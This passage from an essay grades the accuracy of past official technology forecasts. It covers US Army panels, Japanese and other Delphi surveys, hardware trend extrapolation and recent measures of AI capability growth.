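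The review's praise and criticism both came from Army insiders. Lyons had directed the Army Research Laboratory, and Chait had been chief scientist of the Army Materiel Command, the office that arranged the Army's help for the 1992 panels. The manager of the Army's electromagnetic gun programme helped to grade the section on propulsion and guns. That part of the review suggested that the Army might have an electromagnetic artillery gun by 2025, but the Army does not have one.

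It is hard to say which way this biased the grades. The scientists said they didn't need a study to tell them about their own fields, but that this one helped them defend their budgets. *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (Lyons, Chait and Valdes, 2009) reports that every general officer received a copy of the summary. The scientists therefore had a reason to praise the study and a reason to complain that it had neglected their own specialties. They probably weren't flattering it, since they gave it only a C even though they wanted the Army to repeat the exercise.

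The C is low compared with the 76 per cent or better that Kott and Perconti found for other military forecasts from the 1990s, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, whereas the 2008 reviewers made their assessment twelve years earlier and looked mostly at the Army. Neural networks for recognising targets, for example, would count as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule but not under the reviewers'.

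### The same forecasts in 2026

Now that 2020 has passed, six of the AI forecasts can have a second grade.

| Forecast in 1992 | Verdict in 2008 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks could revolutionise weapons, unmanned vehicles and image processing. | Overestimated; also listed as wrong | Right about their importance, partly right about the reasons |
| By 2020 expert systems will approach general problem-solving within one class of problems. | Not progressed as predicted | Wrong about the method; language models now solve many classes of problem |
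| By 2020 programs will understand long texts on well-defined subjects, but not reliably. | Satisfactory | About right for 2020, far too cautious for 2026 |
| Automatic target recognition will improve greatly, with perhaps 10 to 100 times fewer false alarms. | Overestimated | Right about the direction; armies publish too little to check the number |
| Military robots will develop as smart mines, not as mechanical soldiers. | Wrong | Largely right, if small attack drones count |
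| Commanders will direct units through a special battle control language. | Wrong | Still wrong, though armies are testing language models for similar work |

The verdict on robots is the most debatable. In 2008 the Army's best-known ground robots were remote-controlled machines that dealt with roadside bombs and searched caves, and nobody would have called them mines. The war in Ukraine made the panel's idea look much better, because both sides have used enormous numbers of cheap, specialised drones that fly to a target and explode. The panel had written that battlefield robots could be inexpensive and quick to develop but would be vulnerable to countermeasures and soon obsolete, which describes the contest between drones and jammers quite well. A strict grader could still mark the forecast wrong, because the panel had in mind mostly ground devices under computer control, and people steer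 most of these drones by video.

The forecast that legged robots would be "in use by 2020" also looks better now than when it was graded. The reviewers put it on the "wrong" list because the Army had shown little interest, but companies were selling four-legged robots by 2020, and a US Air Force base in Florida began using them on patrols soon afterwards. The forecast was just about true, on a very small scale.

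Some of the forecasts have not come true even with extra time. The computing panel thought that by 2020 the Army would be able to design and make computer chips at depots near the front, and nobody does this. The panel also forecast that specialists would replace programmers as the main producers of software, which had not happened by 2020. That forecast looks better now that people can describe a program in ordinary English and have a language model write it, but the panel shouldn't get full credit for a change that began after the year it named.

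### Were the panels right about neural networks for the right reasons?

In 2008, Lyons and colleagues judged neural networks a disappointment. They also reported that the Army could obtain the pictures it needed for automatic target recognition but "still doesn't have a good way to interpret them". Neural networks later provided one. They quickly took over image recognition after the Toronto team's success in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use them to find people and vehicles in drone video.

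Their verdict was reasonable if the forecast was due within 15 years, but premature if it was due by 2020. The electronics panel's own sentence gives no date. It also contains the word "could" and a condition about investment, so Mullins's team would not have counted it as a forecast.

The panel argued that neural networks would be fast because many simple elements work at once, would keep working if some elements failed, and would fit into small, rugged chips with "little dependence on software". This was a common argument at the time. Roth (1990), writing in the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest*, also presented neural networks as a way to build special-purpose hardware for recognising targets.

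Parallel hardware did prove essential. Krizhevsky trained the ImageNet network on two graphics cards made for video games, which perform many simple calculations at the same time. But his network was software running on general-purpose digital chips. The electronics panel had noted that nearly all neural networks of its day were simulations of this kind, and expected the real gains to come from building them directly in hardware. Companies later designed chips for neural networks, but mostly after the software versions had proved useful, and these chips still depend on a lot of software.

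A more serious omission is that the electronics panel hardly mentioned learning from data, the main reason neural networks later succeeded. The computing panel did describe them as a mechanism for machine learning. It also warned that learning programs can generalise wrongly and are difficult to debug, both of which are still problems. The computing panel therefore described neural networks better but was more cautious than the electronics panel, which gave weaker reasons for its bold forecast.

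The optics panel was right about two of the uses, target recognition and speech, but has so far been wrong about the hardware. Electronic chips do nearly all the calculating, although light carries data between the computers in a data centre.

None of the three panels wrote that much larger networks trained on much more data might behave very differently from the small ones of 1992. They could hardly have tested the idea, since the necessary computers and digital text didn't exist. The opening pages of DARPA's *Neural Network Study*, begun in 1987, include a stronger claim, one participant's "personal view" that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. That was closer to the truth than anything the Council published, although the advance came about 25 years later than "next" implied.

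The electronics panel deserves credit for seeing how much neural networks might matter to armies, but not for explaining why. The computing panel's advice that the Army leave the research to others may have been more useful. University researchers and companies produced the main advances, and the armed forces adapted them.

### The Air Force and Navy studies

The other US services commissioned similar studies a few years later. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *New World Vistas* (1995) took about a year to produce and looked three decades ahead. It started from the capabilities the Air Force would want and worked back to the technology. According to an Air & Space Forces Magazine article of the same name, the study concluded that conflict might spread into space and perhaps cyberspace, that military and commercial networks would become closely entangled, and that stealthy "uninhabited"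 combat aircraft could become significant weapons.

The forecasts about cyberspace and networks have held up well. The one about aircraft is coming true slowly. American drones have fired missiles in combat since 2001, but those drones were slow and easy to see on radar, and the Air Force didn't begin flight tests of uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside its piloted fighters until 2025.

The Air Force study also anticipated the spread of the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation, which the Army's reviewers thought their own study had missed. The difference may be due more to timing than to method, because the Army's panels did most of their work before the Web was public, while the Air Force's advisers wrote when browsers were already available for anyone to download.

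The Navy, like the Army, commissioned its study from the National Research Council. *Technology for the United States Navy and Marine Corps, 2000–2035* appeared in 1997 and devoted a whole volume to information in warfare. The Navy had commissioned it as a ten-year review of a 1986 study, but Lyons and colleagues found that it did not directly refer to the 1986 predictions. They compared the scope and organisation of the Army, Navy and Air Force studies but graded only the Army's, so there are no grades for the other two to compare with its C.

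## Polling thousands of experts for dates: Delphi surveys in Japan and Britain

Since 1971, Japan's government has asked specialists to estimate the year in which each of hundreds of developments, described in one sentence apiece, will happen. Reviewers therefore don't have to decide which sentences are forecasts and when they fall due, as they did with the prose written by the panels that advised the US Army. Japan is the only country to have run surveys of this kind without a break, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). Expert panels have graded the older surveys, which makes the series the longest set of official computing forecasts to have been checked.

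### How the method produces a date

Committees of specialists first write the topics, which are the statements that respondents will date. The wording of each topic shows which stage it refers to: scientific understanding, development, practical use or widespread use. The organisers then send the list to a much larger group, who say when they expect each topic to come true, how important it is and what stands in the way. In the second round the same people see a summary of everyone's answers and may change their own. Cuhls (2016) says in *Shaping the Future* that this lets Japanese experts disagree on paper without confronting one another.

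The official forecast is the median, the middle answer when the organisers sort the years from earliest to latest. In this invented example, nine people in 1990 predict when machines will take dictation from any speaker.

| Round | The nine answers | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1992, 1995, 1998, 2000, 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015, 2030 | 2000 | 1998–2010 |
| Second | 1992, 1998, 2000, 2000, 2003, 2005, 2005, 2010, 2015 | 2003 | 2000–2005 |

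The group now looks much more certain, although nobody has learned anything new about dictation machines. They have only learned what the others think.

In practice the second round changes less than this. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"*, compared the two rounds of a 2014 Japanese survey. About 85 per cent of the answers on when a technology would become feasible stayed the same, and most of the others moved towards the most common answer. The median became two or three years later on about a fifth of the topics, and the range of answers narrowed on about half.

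Each date is based on few people's answers. The 2014 survey had 4,309 respondents in the first round and 1,933 in the second, but they answered only on subjects they chose, so the average topic got 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second. About 60 per cent of respondents rated their own expertise on a topic as low, and only 10 to 20 per cent rated it as high. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, concluded from the 1992 survey that groups made up only of experts would be more reliable. That seems plausible, but they were writing before the forecast dates for most of the 1992 topics had passed, and specialists can be too hopeful about their own subject.

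The poor score for expert opinion in Mullins's sample came from a 1964 RAND study that used the Delphi method. Japan imported the method from the United States a few years later.

### Seventy per cent of what?

Japan's 1971 survey had 644 topics and covered the period to 2000. By 1992, the survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents, and covered the period to 2020. Later surveys have also covered about 30 years. For the survey published in 2010, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics of the first five surveys and marked each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized".

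Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of topics had been realized, fully or in part, and takes this as evidence that the surveys are reasonably reliable. The share of fully realized topics rises over time, but the unrealized 30 per cent hardly shrinks. Some of those topics are too hard, and others no longer matter to anyone.

The figure does not measure timing. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A topic that respondents expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. This standard is much more generous than the 30 per cent window that Mullins used, so the two success rates shouldn't be compared.

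The figure also depends heavily on how partial successes are counted. The Institute for Future Engineering in Tokyo helps run the surveys. Its *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey* separates full from partial successes and gives the percentage of each for every survey roughly 20 years after it took place. The last three columns apply the strict, half-credit and lenient counts to those percentages.

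| Survey | Graded in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 21% | 52.5% | 84% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 20% | 45.5% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 16% | 43.5% | 71% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 10% | 39% | 68% |

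The 1992 survey did slightly better than the 1971 one on the lenient count, but about a third as well on the strict count.

The institute suggests that the decline came from a change in topics. Later surveys had more topics about scientific understanding and widespread use, and panels tend to choose "partially realized" because it is hard to say when something has become widespread. These two kinds of topic grew from 20 to 33 per cent of the list, but that can't explain the whole decline. Even if none of them were ever rated fully realized, and the rest kept the 1971 success rate, the 1992 survey would have scored 23 per cent instead of 10.

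Longer horizons probably mattered more. About 24 per cent of the 1971 topics had near dates, compared with 2 per cent of the 1992 topics, and Yokoo found that topics with early dates were more likely to come true. If most of these topics earned full marks, having fewer of them could explain most of the fall. The 1992 experts had harder topics and may have been no worse at forecasting than the 1971 experts.

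Some of the variation comes from the graders. The institute's data and Cuhls both count partial successes, but the institute's data give the 1977 survey 84 per cent and Cuhls gives it 68. Her figures for 1971, 1982 and 1987 are 69, 73 and 66 per cent. Technologies rarely disappear once they exist, so the 16-point gap must come mostly from stricter judges or a different selection of topics. Differences of a few points between surveys therefore mean very little.

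A more careful regrading gave a result close to the old figure. For the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022), staff took 1,596 topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys and looked for press releases and news reports showing that each had happened. They sent the doubtful ones to a network of experts, and experienced panels made the final judgements. About 70 per cent had come true at least in part, even though the sample included 147 topics from 1992 that earlier panels had marked as failures. But "in part" was again a broad category, which included unclearly defined topics that had happened "to some extent".

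Cuhls, who has worked with the Japanese organisers, calls direct evaluation of the surveys' predictions "nonsense". Like Grunwald, she points out that people act on forecasts, and she counts a forecast as a success if it leads a government to drop a technology. In 1972 Japanese ministries did the opposite, using the first survey's results to signal to companies that they should back the fax machine. Her objection is a good one for technologies that depend on Japanese policy, but weaker for AI, because American and Chinese companies have done most of the recent work and probably paid no attention to the Japanese medians.

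### Korea, Germany and Britain

South Korea graded its first Delphi survey, from 1994, and got very similar results. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) reports on 1,109 technologies that respondents had expected by 2010. Of these, 470 had fully arrived, 331 had partly arrived and 308 had not. The success rate is 42 per cent if only full arrivals count, 57 per cent if partial arrivals get half credit and 72 per cent if they get full credit.

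The lenient figure matches Japan's, but the strict figure is far higher than any Japanese survey's after 20 years. One reason is that the Korean graders left out topics that weren't due yet. Korea was also trying to catch up with the leading industrial countries in the 1990s, and a technology is easier to forecast when someone else has almost finished developing it. Where topics failed, the most common obstacle was technical difficulty (33 per cent), followed by poor economics (16 per cent) and lack of research money (12 per cent).

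Germany worked directly with Japan. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, where Cuhls works, ran a German version of the 1992 survey a year later, and about 30 per cent of the topics in the next survey were common to both countries. Comparing the two groups of experts can reveal national biases, but it doesn't test accuracy, since both groups can make the same mistake.

Britain adopted the Delphi method in 1994 for its first Technology Foresight Programme, which had fifteen panels for different sectors of the economy. Brandes (2009) assessed the experts' estimates in *The UK technology foresight programme*. The next round, in 1999, dropped the Delphi survey, so Britain has no series of forecast dates that could show whether its experts learned from their errors.

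### What happened to the computing topics

Computing and communications have one of the highest shares of fully realized topics in Japan's surveys. The committees were particularly good at imagining what people would do over a network. Every survey included such services, even the early ones, written long before anyone used the word "internet". The table shows the panels' verdicts from the end of 2009 beside a second grade.

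| Topic and year of survey | Median date | Verdict in 2009 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide real-time booking of transport and large hotels (1971) | 1980 | Realized, at least in part | Right, though worldwide coverage came later |
| Direct access to foreign databanks (1971) | 1987 | Realized, at least in part | Right, and a few years early |
| Electronic library of text, pictures and film (1992) | 2005 | Realized, at least in part | Right, and close to the date |
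| ISDN network covering almost every country (1992) | 2004 | Not realized; another technology replaced it | Same |
| Fast development of large software without errors (1992) | 2009 | Not realized; too difficult | Half right: fast, but not free of errors |
| Programming by voice (1977) | 1996 | Not realized; "low needs" | Realized, almost 30 years late |
| AI that mimics the brain's thought process (1992) | 2017 | Partly realized | Depends on what "mimics" means |

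The 1992 topic on ISDN, a digital service that telephone companies sold over ordinary phone lines, failed because the internet did the same job better. The 1982 survey had asked about an "international data communication network" that would reach almost every country from Japan, without naming a technology. Respondents forecast it for 1994, and the panels counted it as realized. The two topics describe nearly the same service, but their outcomes differed because the 1992 committee named the equipment rather than the result.

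The panels' explanations for failed forecasts have held up worse than many of the forecasts. They attributed the failure of voice programming to a lack of demand, which made sense when it meant reading out code one symbol at a time. Plenty of people want it now that a language model can turn a spoken request into a working program. ALPAC made a similar mistake when it measured demand for translation at the price and quality of 1966. The panels also blamed low demand for the failure of electronic newspapers, which the 1987 survey expected people to receive by satellite or broadcast signal by 2001. Readers did want electronic newspapers, but got them over the internet.

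The software topic looks different today because AI models write and test code so quickly. But large programs still go on sale with errors, so the forecast deserves partial credit at most.

The strangest verdict is that artificial thought had been partly achieved by the end of 2009, eight years before the forecast date. It is hard to see what had achieved it. Yokoo lists the topic among thirteen from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, and the panels marked all thirteen "partially realized". Another of the thirteen is that human effort would help to balance the Earth's heat budget. The panels' standards were so loose that an early success is weak evidence of anything.

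A grader in 2026 could reasonably mark the AI topic fully realized, a few years late, because models now reason through long problems. One who takes "mimics" literally would leave it at "partly" realized, since the models weren't built to copy the brain and nobody knows in enough detail how the brain thinks.

### Why the median misses breakthroughs

One person in the invented dictation survey said 1992 in both rounds. She might have seen a prototype that the others hadn't, but the second-round median would still have been 2003 if she had given any other year up to 2003. Using the median limits the effect of wild guesses, but it also limits the effect of well-informed answers that are far from the rest.

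A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey wrote comments suggesting that a breakthrough might come early. According to Yokoo and Koshiba, the survey's combined results could not reflect these comments. In the 1997 survey, experts predicted that farm animals would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

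The problem was larger in biology. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had at least partly come about by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived early. Yokoo suspects that respondents assume anything in the life sciences must take a long time.

The organisers tried to deal with this in the 2014 survey by basing their main analysis on the first round, before feedback could pull unusual answers towards the middle. That keeps more of the disagreement, but readers still can't tell which of the unusual answers to believe. With hundreds of topics, a few people will always expect something very soon, and most of them will be wrong. The 2019 survey went back to the second round.

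### Topics that are always fifteen years away

Other topics have the opposite problem, with forecast dates that keep moving later. In 1977 Japanese experts expected doctors to be able to prevent cancer from spreading by 1993. The forecast in the 1982 survey was 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel of respondents. It was 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the survey published in 2010, experts expected a suitable drug by 2023. The forecast date had moved 30 years later, but in most of these surveys it was between 13 and 20 years away.

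This is partly because of how committees choose topics. They drop the ones that have come true and keep the important ones that haven't, so the topics that appear in every survey are bound to be those that experts have repeatedly got wrong. A reader who looked only at these would think the experts were always too optimistic, and would miss the topics that the committees dropped because they came true.

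Committees also raise the target between surveys. The 1971 survey listed solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20 per cent, and the panels counted that as realized. Later surveys specified the same efficiency in large, cheap cells made of amorphous silicon, which nobody achieved. City traffic control has also been on the list since 1971, but it first meant measuring and directing the flow of cars, and later meant managing people's demand for travel.

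Even so, the cancer dates suggest that respondents had no measure of progress to extrapolate from. When people don't know how far away something is, 15 years is a comfortable answer because it's soon enough to justify research and late enough that nobody expects results yet. The median of such answers contains almost no information about timing.

### AI leaves the list and comes back

The committees' choice of topics was probably a more serious weakness for AI than the dates respondents gave. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched all of Japan's surveys for topics containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

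| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

None of the 832 topics in the 2010 survey mentioned AI, two years before the Toronto team's neural network won the ImageNet contest. The subject was not entirely absent, because a keyword search misses topics about speech recognition or robots that don't use the term. But the committees followed the AI booms and slumps instead of anticipating them. Leaving AI out, like other omissions, does not affect the realization rate.

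By 2019 AI was back in the survey, and respondents had a chance to predict when most of the developments since then would happen. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy's *11th Science and Technology Foresight: Preliminary Delphi Results* (2019) gives one median forecast of when a technology would be feasible somewhere in the world and another of when it would be in use in Japan.

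| Topic in 2019 | Feasible | In use in Japan | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | Widely available from 2022 |
| Conversation that feels natural | 2028 | 2030 | In writing from about 2022, in speech from about 2024 |
| Programs that write, debug and test software | 2029 | 2032 | Models did this well by about 2025 |
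| A theory of how deep learning optimises and generalises | 2028 | 2030 | No complete theory |
| AI automates most work, and about 30% of working-age people don't work | 2032 | 2036 | Not due, and not close |

The experts were too cautious about what AI could do. They expected generated text and pictures to take eight years, but people were using both within about four. Six days before the first round opened in February 2019, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. This gave the respondents a hint, but they had no way to know how much better a larger model would be.

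Their dates also hardly separated the easy problems from the hard ones. The questionnaire offered five-year bands, and 84 of the 107 topics in computing and services had their most likely date of feasibility between 2026 and 2030. Natural conversation and a theory of deep learning both got 2028, but natural conversation arrived years early and the theory may well be late. With almost everything forecast to be about ten years away, the dates give a ministry very little help in deciding what to prepare for first.

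For its latest survey, the institute asked specialists in 2024 about some 836 topics, looking ahead to 2055 (*Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey*, 2024). It is too early to grade the dates, but the importance ratings show what worried the respondents. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) lists the five highest-rated topics, which scored between 95 and 99 on a scale of 0 to 100: recycling in battery manufacture, urban flooding, warnings of failing river banks, protection against computer intrusion, and weather forecasting.

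None of the AI topics that Kishimoto and Tomizawa found scores above 86. The top two are AI that helps to design infrastructure and AI that creates jobs and halves working hours. General AI that outperforms specialists scores 79, and measures to prepare for AI that surpasses people score 78. AI that forms hypotheses and proves them by experiment scores 72, near the bottom of the AI topics. Within two years of the survey, models were finding and proving new theorems, though they still needed people to run most laboratory experiments.

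## Extending hardware trends

Forecasters of computer hardware have had a measured trend to extend since 1965. That year Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Trend extrapolation, which assumes that such a rate will continue, had the highest success rate of the methods in Mullins's study.

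### How a small error grows

If a quantity doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 thinks chip performance doubles every 24 months, and the true figure turns out to be 21 or 27 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 20 years | Years needed to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 2,756-fold | 17.5 |
| 24 months | 1,024-fold | 20 |
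| 27 months | 474-fold | 22.5 |

An error of one eighth in the doubling time makes the forecast for 2020 too low by a factor of 2.7 or too high by a factor of 2.2, but it shifts the date when chips reach a given performance by only two and a half years. Extrapolation therefore predicts dates much more accurately than amounts, and the 30 per cent window that Mullins used tests dates. If performance really doubled every 17 months or so, the forecaster would just pass that test while underestimating the performance of chips in 2020 by a factor of almost 20.

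### Albright's 80 per cent

The best-known evidence that computing suits this method comes from a private forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the US-based Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication had come true on time, compared with below about half in every other field.

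In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for a baffling failure. About 45 per cent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

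Albright attributes the successful forecasts to trends in cost and power, which anyone could see in 1967, and adds that falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. This explanation seems right but incomplete, since "pervasive business use of computers" has no number in it and would have been hard to get wrong. Muehlhauser points out that nobody recorded what other experts of the time would have said about the same 100 items, so we can't tell how surprising the successes were.

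He also thinks that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent of the list to come true. If they gave every item a 90 per cent chance, their Brier score for the whole list was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50 per cent". For the items on computers and communication alone, their score was a respectable 0.17 or so.

Kahn and Wiener did the work for a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, so the result is evidence about computing as a subject of forecasts, not about official forecasters.

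Forecasters can also go wrong by inferring too much from a good trend. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for extending exponential curves, and found 7 per cent of them accurate. Kurzweil graded his own predictions about 2009 and counted 86 per cent as accurate. Part of the gap must come from the grading, but Kurzweil was also predicting what people would do with computers, which hardware trends don't measure.

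### A limit announced twenty years early

Officials have also forecast that a trend would end. In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* said that sequential computers, which carry out one instruction after another, were reaching their speed limit. It said that large further gains would require parallel designs, which split a calculation among many processors.

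This confident forecast was wrong for ordinary computers. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), edited by Fuller and Millett, the performance of single microprocessors grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years before it slowed in the early 2000s. That is at least a 650-fold improvement. A company that rewrote its software for parallel machines in 1985 would have been nearly 20 years early. Firms that sold parallel machines struggled because ordinary processors kept catching up with them. Thinking Machines, which had built computers with up to 65,536 simple processors, went bankrupt in 1994.

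The analysts expected better chip materials and manufacturing to make computers about ten times faster. They were mainly thinking of supercomputers, of which only about 100 of the latest class existed, and for these machines the estimate was good. NEC's SX-2 of 1985 could do 1.3 billion calculations a second at its peak. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in the world in 2002, had 5,120 processors that could each do 8 billion. Single processors of this type had therefore become only about six times faster in 17 years, and the rest of the 30,000-fold gain came from running many of them in parallel.

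These forecasts were wrong because they generalised from the fastest computers to all computers. Microprocessors in 1985 were far slower than supercomputers and had plenty of room to improve.

### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

The limit that finally mattered was heat. The power that a given area of chip uses is roughly

*P* = *N* × *C* × *f* × *V*²

where *N* is the number of switching circuits in the area, *C* the electrical capacitance of each, *f* the clock rate and *V* the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, by a factor *k*. The area then holds *k*² times as many circuits, each with 1/*k* of the capacitance, running *k* times as fast at 1/*k* of the voltage. The changes cancel out and *P* stays the same. With the usual *k* of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice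 as many circuits and ran 40 per cent faster without getting hotter.

Designers raised the clock rate faster than this. Fuller and Millett cite a comparison of two Intel processors, the i486 of 1989 and the Pentium 4 of 2000, that adjusts for differences in manufacturing technology. The newer design was about six times as fast but used 23 times the power. Then the voltage stopped falling, because transistors with a low switching voltage leak current even when they are off. The leakage rises about tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the switching voltage is lowered. By about 2004 the fastest chips used close to 130 watts, the most that a fan could cool, and manufacturers began to put several slower processors on each chip instead.

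In 1985 the Office's analysts mentioned waste heat only as a problem in packaging chips. They were right that physics would eventually limit sequential computers, but they gave readers no way to work out when.

### What the National Research Council expected in 2011

In 2011 the National Research Council estimated that single-processor performance had improved about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade since. Extending the earlier trend from 1994 to 2014 would have given a forecast of a 10,000-fold gain, while the council's estimated rates imply a gain of about 200-fold.

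The committee expected the slow rate to last until at least 2020 and estimated that the gap between the old trend and reality would reach 100-fold by then. But its own two rates imply a gap of about 500-fold, another example of how sensitive these calculations are.

| Expected in 2011 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single processors will only about double in speed from 2010 to 2020. | About right |
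| Manufacturers will soon sell chips with hundreds of processors. | Late; ordinary server chips had nearly 200 by about 2024 |
| Power will limit even parallel computers within a decade. | Right |
| If growth continues, servers will use over 5% of US electricity by 2016. | Wrong; the share was about 2% |
| Computing will need more chips designed for particular tasks. | Right, above all for AI |

The committee's electricity forecast assumed that growth of about 14 per cent a year would continue, but it failed because companies learned to run their data centres much more efficiently. Data centres' share of electricity use reached 4.4 per cent in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so the forecast was roughly seven years early.

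The committee's main worry was software. It saw no alternative to parallel chips and "no guarantee" that programmers would learn to use them widely, and warned that growth in computing would otherwise be over. It illustrated the difficulty with Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from *n* processors when only a fraction *p* of the work can be divided among them:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

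Under Amdahl's law, if 99 per cent of a program can be divided among 256 processors, it runs only 72 times faster, because the other 1 per cent must still run on a single processor. The committee doubted that most software could avoid this limit. Hennessy (2020), a computer architect, later argued that the law had ended the "easy" era of adding processors to a chip.

Both were right about most software. Computing kept growing anyway because neural networks, which need a great deal of computation, can be split extremely well across many processors. If 99.99 per cent of a program's work can be shared, it runs 250 times faster on the same 256 processors.

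### Did the committee see neural networks coming?

The committee behind Fuller and Millett's report was well placed to foresee the use of graphics chips for neural networks. Two of its 13 members worked for NVIDIA, whose graphics chips the University of Toronto team used to win the ImageNet contest in 2012, and another worked for Google. Fuller and Millett discuss adapting graphics chips to general calculation. They also list "architectural support for machine learning" among possible uses, with encryption, satellite navigation and video analysis. But the chapters on power and parallel programming do not mention neural networks.

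This omission is fair to count because the evidence already existed. In 2009, a Stanford group reported training neural networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor.

The committee even analysed the type of calculation that neural networks spend most of their time on, the multiplication of tables of numbers. To show why programs should keep data close to the processor, it considered multiplying two square tables, each with 10,000 rows, which takes 2 trillion arithmetic operations. Done in random order, the multiplication needs two memory accesses for every operation. If the program splits the tables into blocks of 100 by 100, it can do 50 operations for every access. Graphics chips run neural networks so well largely because the networks rely on this kind of multiplication.

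The committee deserves credit for suggesting that the solution might be a small set of programming systems, each suited to particular applications, with NVIDIA's CUDA as an example. AI developed in much this way, with a few specialists writing the parallel code and everyone else using it without having to think about processors.

### From computation to ability

A legislature can't tell from a forecast that chips will be a thousand times faster whether computers will be able to translate a newspaper. To predict that, the forecaster also needs to know how much computation people will pay for and how much better a program gets with more of it.

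Official bodies linked progress in AI to computing power before 2020. DARPA's late-1980s study of neural networks concluded that inadequate hardware was holding back important applications. In 2011 the National Research Council wrote that accurate translation required very large models or learning from large collections of text. It also saw "the intersection of massive data with massive computational capability" as a new opportunity to work on problems that conventional analysis had failed to solve. In 2016 a White House report named more powerful computers as one cause of recent progress in AI.

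The 2011 passage on data and computation nearly describes how language models later succeeded. But no well-known official report before 2020 turned the connection into a forecast, with a rate of growth and a date for some ability. Private forecasters did, including Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 he estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the hardware trend to predict when computers would match it. He expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

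Officials had some excuse, since they had little data on how ability depends on computation. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published measurements showing that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as its training computation grows, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase. Even these measurements don't show which tasks a model will be able to do.

Extending Moore's law from 2010 would also have underestimated the computation used to train leading AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, that computation grew roughly fourfold a year after 2010, or about a millionfold in a decade, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. Most of the difference came from larger budgets, which paid for more chips and longer training, and, to a lesser extent, from chips designed for AI.

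### Extending ability itself

By 2025 official reports were directly extending the trend in training computation. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which independent experts wrote for about 30 governments, calculated that if growth continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training computation by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The experts didn't use these figures to predict what the models would be able to do, and they disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. Companies publish too little about their training to show whether the 2026 figure was right.

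A newer measure avoids the conversion. METR, a research group that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

Governments soon adopted the idea. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used a stricter standard of 80 per cent success and put the length of programming tasks at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

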